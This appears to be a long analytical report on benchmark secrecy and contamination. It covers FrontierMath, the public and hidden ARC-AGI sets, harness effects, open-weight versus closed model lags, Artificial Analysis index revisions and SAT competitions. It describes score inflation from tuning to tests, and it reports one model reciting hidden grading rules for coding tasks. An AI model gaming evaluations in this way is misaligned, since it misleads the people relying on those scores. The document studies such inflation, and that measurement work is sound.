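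The economic models don't include trust, which Truong and colleagues discuss separately through five cases. Stanford's HELM publishes its questions, answers and methods, so anybody can check it or train on it. Scale AI's SEAL rankings keep the questions and much of the design private, so outsiders have to trust the company about both. The SAT comes closer to what Truong and colleagues recommend. Its makers keep the questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The cases show that a test can keep its questions secret and its design public for decades, but the SAT differs from FrontierMath in that no test-taker owns most of its questions.

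FrontierMath met much of this recommendation. Epoch kept the questions private and published its instructions to the models, its code and some sample problems. But readers could not have learned from these materials that OpenAI had the answers or that two in five problems had errors. Secret tests therefore also need a public record of who owns the questions, who has seen them and how the evaluator chose any holdout, as well as an outside check of a random sample. If independent mathematicians had confidentially reviewed 20 randomly chosen problems, they could have expected to find errors in about eight, whereas Epoch's original estimate implied one or two.

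A neutral holder of the test would remove the conflict of interest but not the need for these checks. Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high because it is a neutral government body. Epoch depends on outside money, some of it from companies whose models it tests. xAI, for example, paid for the evaluation of Grok 4, which scored 2% on Tier 4. Epoch disclosed the payment and kept the right to publish whatever it found.

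Epoch has since set different terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on that benchmark, developers can pay for access to the programs that check solutions, and Epoch promises to grant access uniformly and give nobody exclusive access. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes another set, FrontierMath Erdős, of 68 problems that were open as of August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets computers verify proofs.

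An unsolved problem has no answer for a funder to receive or a developer to memorise, and anyone can check a Lean proof by computer. But a problem can't be reused once its solution is public, and a test made of unsolved problems can't distinguish between models that solve none of them. GPT-5.4 Pro, which set the Tier 4 record at 38%, solved none of the open problems Epoch gave it.

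## ARC-AGI: public, semi-private and private puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the puzzles in ARC-AGI to be easy for people and hard for machines, whereas FrontierMath's problems are hard for almost everyone. He published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019, and in 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded the non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and its competitions. Like Epoch, ARC Prize takes money from AI companies, but it states in its testing policy that sponsors get no access to the hidden puzzles.

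Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be right. A language model receives the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each of ten colours.

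*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC-AGI's defining feature as that no task can be prepared for in advance. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a model that has memorised the answers to 400 puzzles can't reuse them on the next. Solving the puzzles requires only ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so training on more internet text shouldn't help much either.

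### Who may run on which set

ARC-AGI-1 had 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and 100 private ones. In mid-2024 ARC Prize added 100 semi-private puzzles for testing closed models. ARC-AGI-2, from early 2025, has 120 puzzles in each of its public evaluation, semi-private and private sets, and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) counts another 1,000 for training. The rules differ by set:

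- Anyone may use the public puzzles for any purpose.
- ARC Prize runs commercial models on the semi-private set, through the developers' servers. It requires the developers to agree not to keep the data, leaves web search switched off, and caps the cost of a run at $10,000.
- The private set decides the competition on Kaggle. Entries run there without internet access on four graphics processors and have 12 hours for 240 puzzles, half of them semi-private, which is three minutes each. A closed commercial model can't take part.

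ARC Prize tests a commercial service only if it earns more than $10 million a month, on the theory that paying customers push a developer towards general ability. Meta earned far more than that when it entered a customised Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, so the rule is weak protection against tuning to the benchmark.

The sets are easy to confuse. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris announced that his fellow researcher Ryan Greenblatt had scored 51% on the "test set" with GPT-4o, when the record was 34%. Melanie Mitchell explains in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the 51% came from part of the public evaluation set and the 34% from the private one. Greenblatt's method couldn't run on the private set because it needed internet access to reach GPT-4o.

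### Were the sets equally hard?

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives scores on two sets of ARC-AGI-1 for the same five systems:

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's method, with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, winner in 2020 | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

The 22-point drop for icecuber is nearly five standard errors. Its author could study the public puzzles while writing the program, which searches by brute force for a sequence of grid operations, and the language models could have read those puzzles in training. But the public set was also easier. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the flaws of ARC-AGI-1, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) had already warned that the sets seemed to differ in difficulty for people. The effects of difficulty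 and exposure can't be separated using the scores in the table. Greenblatt's result also doesn't fit a uniform difference in difficulty, since a set that was a third harder for every system should have lowered his score to about 28%.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 66 papers, found that scores typically drop 10–20% from public to private sets, but only 13 of the papers reported both scores.

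Another worry was that all four competitions from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles, and the organisers reported about 10,000 scores on them to contestants. With so few puzzles, the Hoeffding and union bounds allow for one of 10,000 entries to score 25 points away from its true accuracy, even if all the entries were fixed in advance. Reuse seems to have done little damage, as on Kaggle generally. The ARChitects, the winning team of 2024, scored 53.5% on the private set and 56.0% on the semi-private set, which contestants had hardly used. If the team had overfitted to the private puzzles, it should have scored higher on them than on the semi-private ones, though with 100 puzzles in each set, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

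For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize paid 407 people to try candidate puzzles. It kept a puzzle only if at least two of them solved it, then divided the puzzles into sets whose average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. When a single program seemed able to solve two puzzles, reviewers removed the overlap. In the 2025 competition, contestants saw only their semi-private scores until the end, and the private scores decided the ranking.

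ARC Prize still didn't assign puzzles to the sets at random. It preferred to put newly written puzzles in the private sets and kept already public puzzles public. Sets matched on human accuracy may also differ in difficulty for a machine. ARC Prize's policy treats public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-2 as agreeing if they are within 3 points, which is too strict. If the puzzles behave like independent draws, chance alone would produce a larger difference more often than not for a system that solves half of them.

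### Practice on the training set

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its reasoning model o3 on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues report that the preview scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000. The best competition entry that year had reached 55.5%. At those estimated rates, 100 puzzles would cost $20,000 and $2 million, both above the current cap. OpenAI had trained this preview on part of the public training set.

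The version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, 23 points below the cheaper preview run. That drop is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how much the ARC training raised the preview's score, because the preview probably used far more computing per puzzle and the released model may have differed in other ways. A score for the same preview without the ARC training would have been much more informative.

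OpenAI stayed within the rules by training on the public training set, which Chollet and colleagues describe as a collection intended for training models and which contestants also use. However, Chollet's 2019 definition of general intelligence refers to problems that a system was neither designed nor trained for. ARC Prize also aims to test people and machines under the same conditions, but the comparison was uneven because the people it paid got only a short tutorial, while the preview had practised on hundreds of ARC puzzles. The preview's score therefore showed how well a model solves new ARC puzzles after extensive practice, whereas the human scores showed how well people solve them with almost none.

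The released version of o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, matching the best of the other systems tested. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as noise.

### The colour code

In late 2025 ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of digits, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model still wrote in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses those colours for 3 and 6. The prompt did not include this mapping, so the model must have learned it in training.

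Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data were well represented in Gemini's training, and that models can now overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 even though the scored puzzles are hidden. They couldn't tell whether this was accidental or intentional, or how many points it added. Knowing the colour code can't add much to a score, since the digits contain the same information. A model trained on the public internet would also pick up the code from six years of discussion of the puzzles. Knowing it is therefore good evidence of familiarity with the format, but not of leaked puzzles.

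A developer could adapt a model to the format without seeing any hidden puzzles. They could recombine the kinds of rule in the public puzzles, such as falling objects and counted holes, into thousands of similar puzzles and train the model on those. The model becomes quick at reading grids from digits, guessing the kinds of rule that ARC's designers like, and checking guesses against the examples. These skills also help with the hidden puzzles, because the same organisation made them in the same style. Chollet and colleagues say this kind of overfitting becomes possible when the public and private sets are too similar. ARC Prize matched the sets of ARC-AGI-2 so that scores on one would predict scores on another, but a closer match also lets more of the benefit of practice carry over to the hidden set.

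Competitors do this openly. The team NVARC won in 2025 by scoring 24.03% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2, using large amounts of synthetic data and test-time training, in which a model trains further on the few examples in each new puzzle before answering it. The Tiny Recursive Model, a specialised network with only 7 million parameters and no general pre-training, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It can't hold a conversation or write a program, so a respectable ARC score doesn't require general ability.

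Software around a model can raise the score as well. The company Poetiq built a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro propose, check and revise its answers. ARC Prize verified that this lifted the model from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the public games are only a demonstration, and their mechanics have limited overlap with those of the hidden games. This makes practice on the public games less useful.

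It also makes the sets harder to compare. The paper describes the private games as harder, but under ARC Prize's policy, the public games are considered harder than the semi-private ones, and scores are expected to be higher on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, scored 13.3% on the public games, above its official score of 7.8%. One model's results can't establish which set is harder, especially with only 25 public games. One competitor told ARC Prize that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the hidden ranking.

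The harness turned out to matter far more than the set. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders describe how ARC Prize's official harness handled memory in July:

- The model reasons privately before each action. The harness then discards that reasoning and keeps only the moves and the model's short visible notes.
- Once the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part.

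A person in this position would have to work out the game again from her notes before every move. OpenAI switched on two features that its products use. One keeps the private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text.

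ARC Prize has since reported results for both arrangements. It calls the minimal one the Standard harness and the one with a developer's own memory features the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games in September 2026, by how much reasoning the model could do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
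| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but the gap is more than 35 points at every level. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Oddly, no reasoning did better than a little reasoning in the Standard column. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that can't reason privately may write its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps. But each score comes from a single run, so the difference could be partly chance.

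All twelve runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000, above the $10,000 maximum in ARC Prize's policy. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the same limit for the systems it displays.

OpenAI argues that an evaluator should test a model with the settings customers use, because scores from a generic harness partly reflect the harness's own limitations. ARC Prize thinks the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but didn't claim it was AGI.

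OpenAI has the better case about what Astra can do. The memory features weren't written for these games, customers get them too, and people also remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rivals have no access to the adapter. That is true of OpenAI's software, but other developers can supply their own. To measure progress, though, the harness has to stay the same. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a rise of 92 points. On the Standard harness the rise was 55 points, so the other 37 came from changing the harness. Harness effects on SWE-bench were mostly much smaller. Neither column shows whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games.

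Newer models still score higher with the adapter than without it. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*). *ARC Prize 2026*, an article by Faisal (2026) for the small news site Paktechstan, reports that Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. If these figures are right, which company is ahead depends on the harness.

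### Above 90% on hidden puzzles

Hiding the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles did not keep them difficult for long. Commercial models' scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to above 90% by July 2026. In the competition, the best score on the private set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, when four teams passed 85%. The winner was Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Austrian Fields Model Initiative. Her system used open-source AI and no internet connection, according to the initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

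Leaked answers could in principle have helped the commercial models, since their developers' servers had processed the semi-private puzzles. But leaks can hardly explain Chen's result, because ARC Prize never sent the private puzzles to those servers and her system couldn't contact anyone during the test. Her score shows that a machine can solve nine in ten of these puzzles without having seen them, so leaks aren't needed to explain the commercial scores either.

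The hidden sets did not protect against practice on the puzzle format. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public ranking for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than the 2025 winner's score on the private set, even though the model is far too small to have much general knowledge.

Changing the format revealed a drop in performance that more hidden puzzles in the old format would not have shown. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 by early 2026. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March, every leading model scored below 1%. Its games were also a harder kind of task, and the harness discarded the models' reasoning, so losing the benefit of practice on the old format explains only part of the drop.

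## Open-weight and closed models: the gap on public tests and on hidden ones

Yi-Chia Chen could build her winning ARC entry on open-weight AI because some developers let anyone download their models' trained parameters. Closed models, which include most of the strongest, are available only through their developers' services. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones differ by a factor of nearly two, depending on whether the tests are public or hidden.

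### A clock for every score

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, measured how many months open models lagged behind closed ones. On most of the benchmarks, the analysts set a threshold at every 5% of the scale. The lag at each threshold is the time between the release of the first closed model to reach it and the release of the first open model to do so. For example, OpenAI's closed model o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first to reach several thresholds. R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, reached some of the same ones, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models came first at several thresholds on one benchmark, the analysts counted the pair only once.

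The analysts date each lag to the open model's release. If they dated it to the closed model's release, recent lags would look too short, because they could only measure the lag for recent closed models that an open model had matched quickly.

Across about 110 measures, open-weight models are estimated to lag closed ones by 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of R1 and have grown since. The analysts suspect that developers of open models filter benchmark items out of their training data less thoroughly, train towards the tests, or both. They also guess that the lag on real work is longer still, because closed developers have more paying customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores.

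Four extra months of lag can mean a small or a large difference in score, depending on the test. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose by 6 points in the six months to February 2026, or about 4 points in four months. Commercial scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to above 90% in 14 months, or about 25 points in four months. A few points of inflation can therefore hide months of lag on a test where scores rise slowly.

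### Why the private lag may be too long

The two groups of benchmarks don't test the same skills. The public ones include GSM8K, MMLU, GPQA Diamond and other exams, along with two coding tests. The private ones include FrontierMath, both static versions of ARC-AGI, a test of reading long stories, and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can finish about half the time. Open models could be weaker at research mathematics and long tasks even if nobody had tuned them to school exams. The analysts also sorted the benchmarks by skill and found the longest lag in reasoning, but all three reasoning tests were private, so the lag could come from weaker reasoning or from tuning to public tests.

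Faulty hosting can also lower an open model's score. An evaluator who wants to keep test items off a Chinese developer's servers can run the open model through another company that promises not to store the data, but some of these hosts run the model with subtle faults. Differences between hosts are common enough that Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched an index of them in August under the heading "Same Model, Different Accuracy". Evaluators have less reason to avoid the developer's servers when the questions are public, so poor hosting would mainly lengthen the lag on private tests.

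Closed developers may also have had more exposure to the private tests. OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's answers, and closed developers' servers processed ARC's semi-private puzzles. If either raised closed models' scores, those models crossed some thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, which makes the lag of open-weight models look longer than it is.

Evaluators haven't tested every open model on every private benchmark, and a measured lag ends only when a tested open model crosses the threshold. On ARC-AGI-2, the last open model with an official score was Kimi K2.5 from January 2026, which produced a lag of about ten months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, later ran its own version of the test and gave the open DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%. The analysts left that result out because CAISI's setup differed from ARC Prize's. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% on CAISI's version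 and about 69% on the official one. A similar official score for DeepSeek would have added lags of about five months and eight to nine months.

To deal with such gaps, the analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would probably have crossed a threshold first, and reject the clock if so. They sometimes overruled it, always to accept a clock it had rejected. They published the data and the reasons for each decision so others can check them. Luck is harder to correct for. The first model past a threshold often had a slightly lucky run, and most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early.

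The 110 clocks also provide less evidence than 110 independent measurements would. One strong release such as R1 can stop clocks on many benchmarks on the same day, so the current estimate depends on a handful of open models. Tuning to public tests would produce the longer lag seen on private tests, but the different skills, the hosting and the exposure of closed developers would have the same effect.

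### Other estimates in months

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out eight and a half months apart, so the score difference suggests a longer lag than four months.

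The lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison. In Epoch's table, the open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but GPT-5 had come within 2 points of Kimi K2.6's score more than eight months before Kimi's release. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the 8-point gap, though much of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike. The four-month average is therefore rough, and it is hard to tell a lag of four months from one of six with this index.

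Estimates of the trend also differ. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But the 17-benchmark analysis had found a growing lag over roughly the same period. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses only the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. The lag on that index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was 3.4 months for the best open model, GLM-5.2. Only about a fifth of the index came from private tests at the time.

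### Artificial Analysis hides more of its index

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of about nine tests. Over five months in 2026 it tripled the weight of tests whose items or answers it keeps private. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* and the company's announcements record these steps:

| Version | Released | Private weight | Main changes |
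|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June | 20% | New versions of three tests for agents |
| 4.2 | September | 40% | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf added, GPQA Diamond dropped |
| 4.3 | September | 45% | AutomationBench added, Terminal-Bench replaced by a new version |
| 5.0 | October | 60% | FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond added, four tests dropped |

Artificial Analysis (2026) said it used private tests in version 4.2 because they reduce "the ability for labs to game evaluations". It also said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during several major launches.

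The largest private tests each have 15% of the weight. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from simulated business projects, such as writing a report from thousands of emails, spreadsheets and transcripts. AA-Omniscience asks 3,000 factual questions and penalises wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. FrontierCode has 132 tasks in real open-source projects. The AI company Cognition built it with the people who maintain those projects, and it measures whether a change is good enough for them to accept. METR had found that changes that passed SWE-bench's tests often were not. A program runs hidden tests, a language model applies a list of criteria, and a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Because the projects are public, a scanner also gives zero to any attempt in which the model looked up the solution.

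### From 3 points to 12

The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the leading model's advantage over the best open model grew from 3 points on version 4.3 of the index to 12 on version 5. It concluded that the new version had removed score gains that developers had made by optimising for public questions.

The gap was 9 points when Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3, with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra leading at 53 and the best open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, at 44. The 3-point gap must date from after newer models had arrived. The most likely candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, since it also accounts for the 12-point gap on version 5, where it scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

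Moonshot had promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November but hadn't yet done so. Among the models people could download, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shared the best score, 32. That was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and 4 behind Claude Haiku 5.5. The gap on version 5 was therefore 12 points if K3.1 Pro counts as open, and 26 if it doesn't.

Following the same models through an update is a fairer way to measure its effect. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) for April, Artificial Analysis (2026) for June and July, and the announcement of version 4.3. Willison (2026) gives the earlier score of DeepSeek's August model, and the version 5.0 scores come from Google DeepMind and IT之家.

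| Update | Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1 | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Kimi K2.6 (open) | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | Kimi K3 (open) | 57 | 44 | −13 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version (open) | 53 | 36 | −17 |
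| 4.3 to 5.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| 4.3 to 5.0 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 49 | −4 |
| 4.3 to 5.0 | GLM-5.3 (open) | 44 | 32 | −12 |

Open models lost more points than closed ones in every update, including the June update, which added no private test. In June, the two open models lost an average of 4.5 points more than GPT-5.5. When the weight of private tests then rose from 20% to 45%, open models lost 4 points more than closed ones. Open models seem to lose several points more than closed ones on new and harder tests, whether or not the items are private.

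The second update also lowered the open models' scores by different amounts. Kimi K3 lost only one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol, while DeepSeek's model lost five more. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with GSM1k, where the drop depended much more on who made the model than on whether it was open.

The October update looks different, because GLM-5.3 lost 12 points while the two closed models lost nothing on average. But the two closed models were tied in September and 8 points apart in October, so a change in the mix of tests can shift the gap between models by that much for reasons unrelated to open weights. With only one open model and two closed ones, it's hard to say how much of GLM-5.3's loss is due to hidden items.

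### A longer ruler

Some of the growth from 3 points to 12 comes from the scale itself, because removing easy questions widens the gap between scores. For version 5, Artificial Analysis took CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Suppose two models both solve those 30, and one solves 20 of the remaining 40 while the other solves 10. On all 70 problems they score 71% and 57%, a difference of 14 points. On the remaining 40 they score 50% and 25%, a difference of 25 points, although neither model has changed. Artificial Analysis also removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy.

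Models that run at several levels of reasoning effort provide a way to estimate the size of this stretching. IT之家 reports that the spread between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest scores grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5, while GPT-6.1 Sol's spread doubled to 20. Each model has the same training at every effort level, so exposure to public tests is unlikely to explain the wider spread. If the gap between open and closed models had stretched by the same factor, between 1.45 and 2, a 3-point gap would have grown to 4 to 6 points.

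That leaves 6 to 8 of the 12 points unexplained. This estimate is rough because extra effort may help most on the long tasks that version 5 emphasises, and version 5 may widen score differences between developers by a different amount than it widens those between effort levels.

Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index along with version 5, partly to deal with changing tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability together. The method can correct for a harder set of tests, but it can't detect tuning by itself, because a model that gained 5 points from having seen the questions looks the same as one that is slightly more able.

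### Wide gaps on tests anyone can download

IT之家 highlighted two tests where open-weight models trailed most clearly. On HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks done on the command line, K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

Secrecy can't explain the parts of the gap that come from HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, because both tests are public. Artificial Analysis' methodology table marks HLE-Diamond as not private, and the page links to public copies of both. HLE-Diamond has 10% of the weight in the total score, so the 31-point difference on it accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5. Terminal-Bench-Science has 15% of the weight and accounts for 4.4 of the 11 points between K3.1 Pro and Astra.

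Difficulty probably explains some of it. In April, the leading open models were only 6 points behind on the whole index but already much further behind on its hardest tests. They scored 34–36% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 44% for GPT-5.5, and 43–46% on a hard version of Terminal-Bench, against 61%. Both tests were public. On CritPt, whose solutions were private, the open models scored 4–12%, against 27% for GPT-5.5.

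HLE-Diamond also puts models that can't process images at a disadvantage. Before switching to it, Artificial Analysis used only the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but 272 of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions come with an image. A model that can't process images gets only the text and is still marked on all 1,000. If it would have answered half of the image questions correctly with the images, it loses up to 13.6 points on the test and 1.4 on the index.

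Kimi K3.1 Pro did lead one public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a score of 67%. Its 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science is surprising by comparison, because many of the same people made both tests, the format is the same, and Artificial Analysis runs both in the same harness. K3.1 Pro scored 33 points lower on the second test than on the first. Astra scored at most 4 points lower, because its score on the first was no higher than 67%. The difference between the two drops is at least 29 points, with a standard error of about 11, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

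Tuning to Terminal-Bench 4.0 would explain the drop. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had found that K3.1 Pro could list hidden grading rules for about half of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, and version 4.0 has 66 tasks. A model that had picked up such rules would score higher on that test but not on a new one about earth science. But K3.1 Pro may also know less science, which would fit its weak result on HLE-Diamond. Either way, the new test was public, so the drop came from its newness or its subject matter, not from hidden items.

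### An open model ahead on hidden code

On FrontierCode, a coding test that Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels private, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28.0%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 25.2%. With 132 tasks, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, so the four were about level. On the whole index, though, DeepSeek's model was 18 points behind Argon. If hidden items had exposed tuning by open developers in general, FrontierCode should have been one of their worst tests, because it was private and new to the index, and there are plenty of public coding benchmarks to tune to.

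A closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, still had the highest score on FrontierCode. But a general inability to handle unseen coding tasks isn't what holds DeepSeek's model back on the index as a whole.

Revelo's *Code Index*, which uses the vendor's own private task sets modelled on SWE-Lancer and two versions of Terminal-Bench, gives similar results. Claude Opus 5 leads with 48.3, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 38.9, is only half a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 trails Sol by 3.3 points, close to its gaps of 2 and 3 points on versions 4.1 and 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. Revelo ran the models in different harnesses, so small differences mean little. If it also ran each model on the public originals in the same harness, the drop from public to private tasks would measure tuning much more directly than a change in an index does.

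Closed models also help to score some of the private tests. In AA-Briefcase, judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare two models' reports for the quality of their analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce any bias towards a judge's own model family, but none of them comes from an open developer. If each judge rates its own family's style slightly higher, all three companies' models gain a small advantage over open models. FrontierCode shows no obvious sign of this bias, since its judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored lower than DeepSeek's model.

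### Separating the causes

A random split of one pool of tasks into public and hidden halves would remove most of these difficulties. Once a new generation of models had come out, the evaluator would run them all in the same harness, with carefully checked hosting, and compare the public-hidden gap of the open models with that of the closed ones:

$$(\text{open}_{\text{public}} - \text{open}_{\text{hidden}}) - (\text{closed}_{\text{public}} - \text{closed}_{\text{hidden}})$$

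If open models are weaker at a certain kind of task, they'll be weaker on both halves and the weakness cancels out. So does the effect of poor hosting, if it lowers both scores equally. A positive result would mean that open models had gained more from publication than closed ones.

Artificial Analysis already has some of the data for a test like this. The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions, and the company published 600 of them before dropping those from the new version. Kimi K3 answered 46% correctly. At that accuracy, the difference between a model's scores on the 600 published questions and the 5,400 others would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. Comparing that difference with a closed model's would raise the standard error to 3.0 points. A gain on the published questions that was 10 points larger for Kimi than for the closed model would stand out, and averaging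 over several open and closed models could reveal a smaller one. The comparison would be clean only if the company chose the 600 at random.

AutomationBench offers another opportunity to compare models' scores on public and hidden tests. Its maker, the software company Zapier, has both a public version and the private set of 657 tasks that Artificial Analysis uses. A program checks the results, so they don't depend on a judge's preferences.

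## The measured speed of progress: SAT solvers and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most of the comparisons so far show how inflated a score was at one moment, but inflation distorts the measured speed of progress only if it changes over time. Checking for such a change takes years of results, both on tests that developers could prepare for and on tests they couldn't. Few AI benchmarks stay useful that long, but computer scientists have a longer record for SAT solvers, an older kind of program that solves logic problems.

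### A competition that collects its own problems

A SAT (satisfiability) problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, such as "(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)". A program called a SAT solver must find values that make the whole formula true, or prove that none exist. Engineers use solvers to verify hardware designs.

Researchers have held a regular competition for solvers since 2002. Froleyks, Heule and colleagues (2021), in *SAT Competition 2020*, describe how the organisers put together 400 problems for that year's main contest:

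1. Every team that entered a solver had to supply 20 problems that no earlier competition had used. Other people could send problems too, and 27 contributors sent 1,260 in total.
2. The organisers discarded problems that MiniSat, an older standard solver, could solve within ten minutes. That left 1,012.
3. They drew up to 14 problems at random from each contributor, aiming for seven that have a solution and seven that don't. After they removed a few at random, 300 remained.
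4. They added 100 problems from earlier competitions, also drawn at random, and avoided the kinds already among the new ones.

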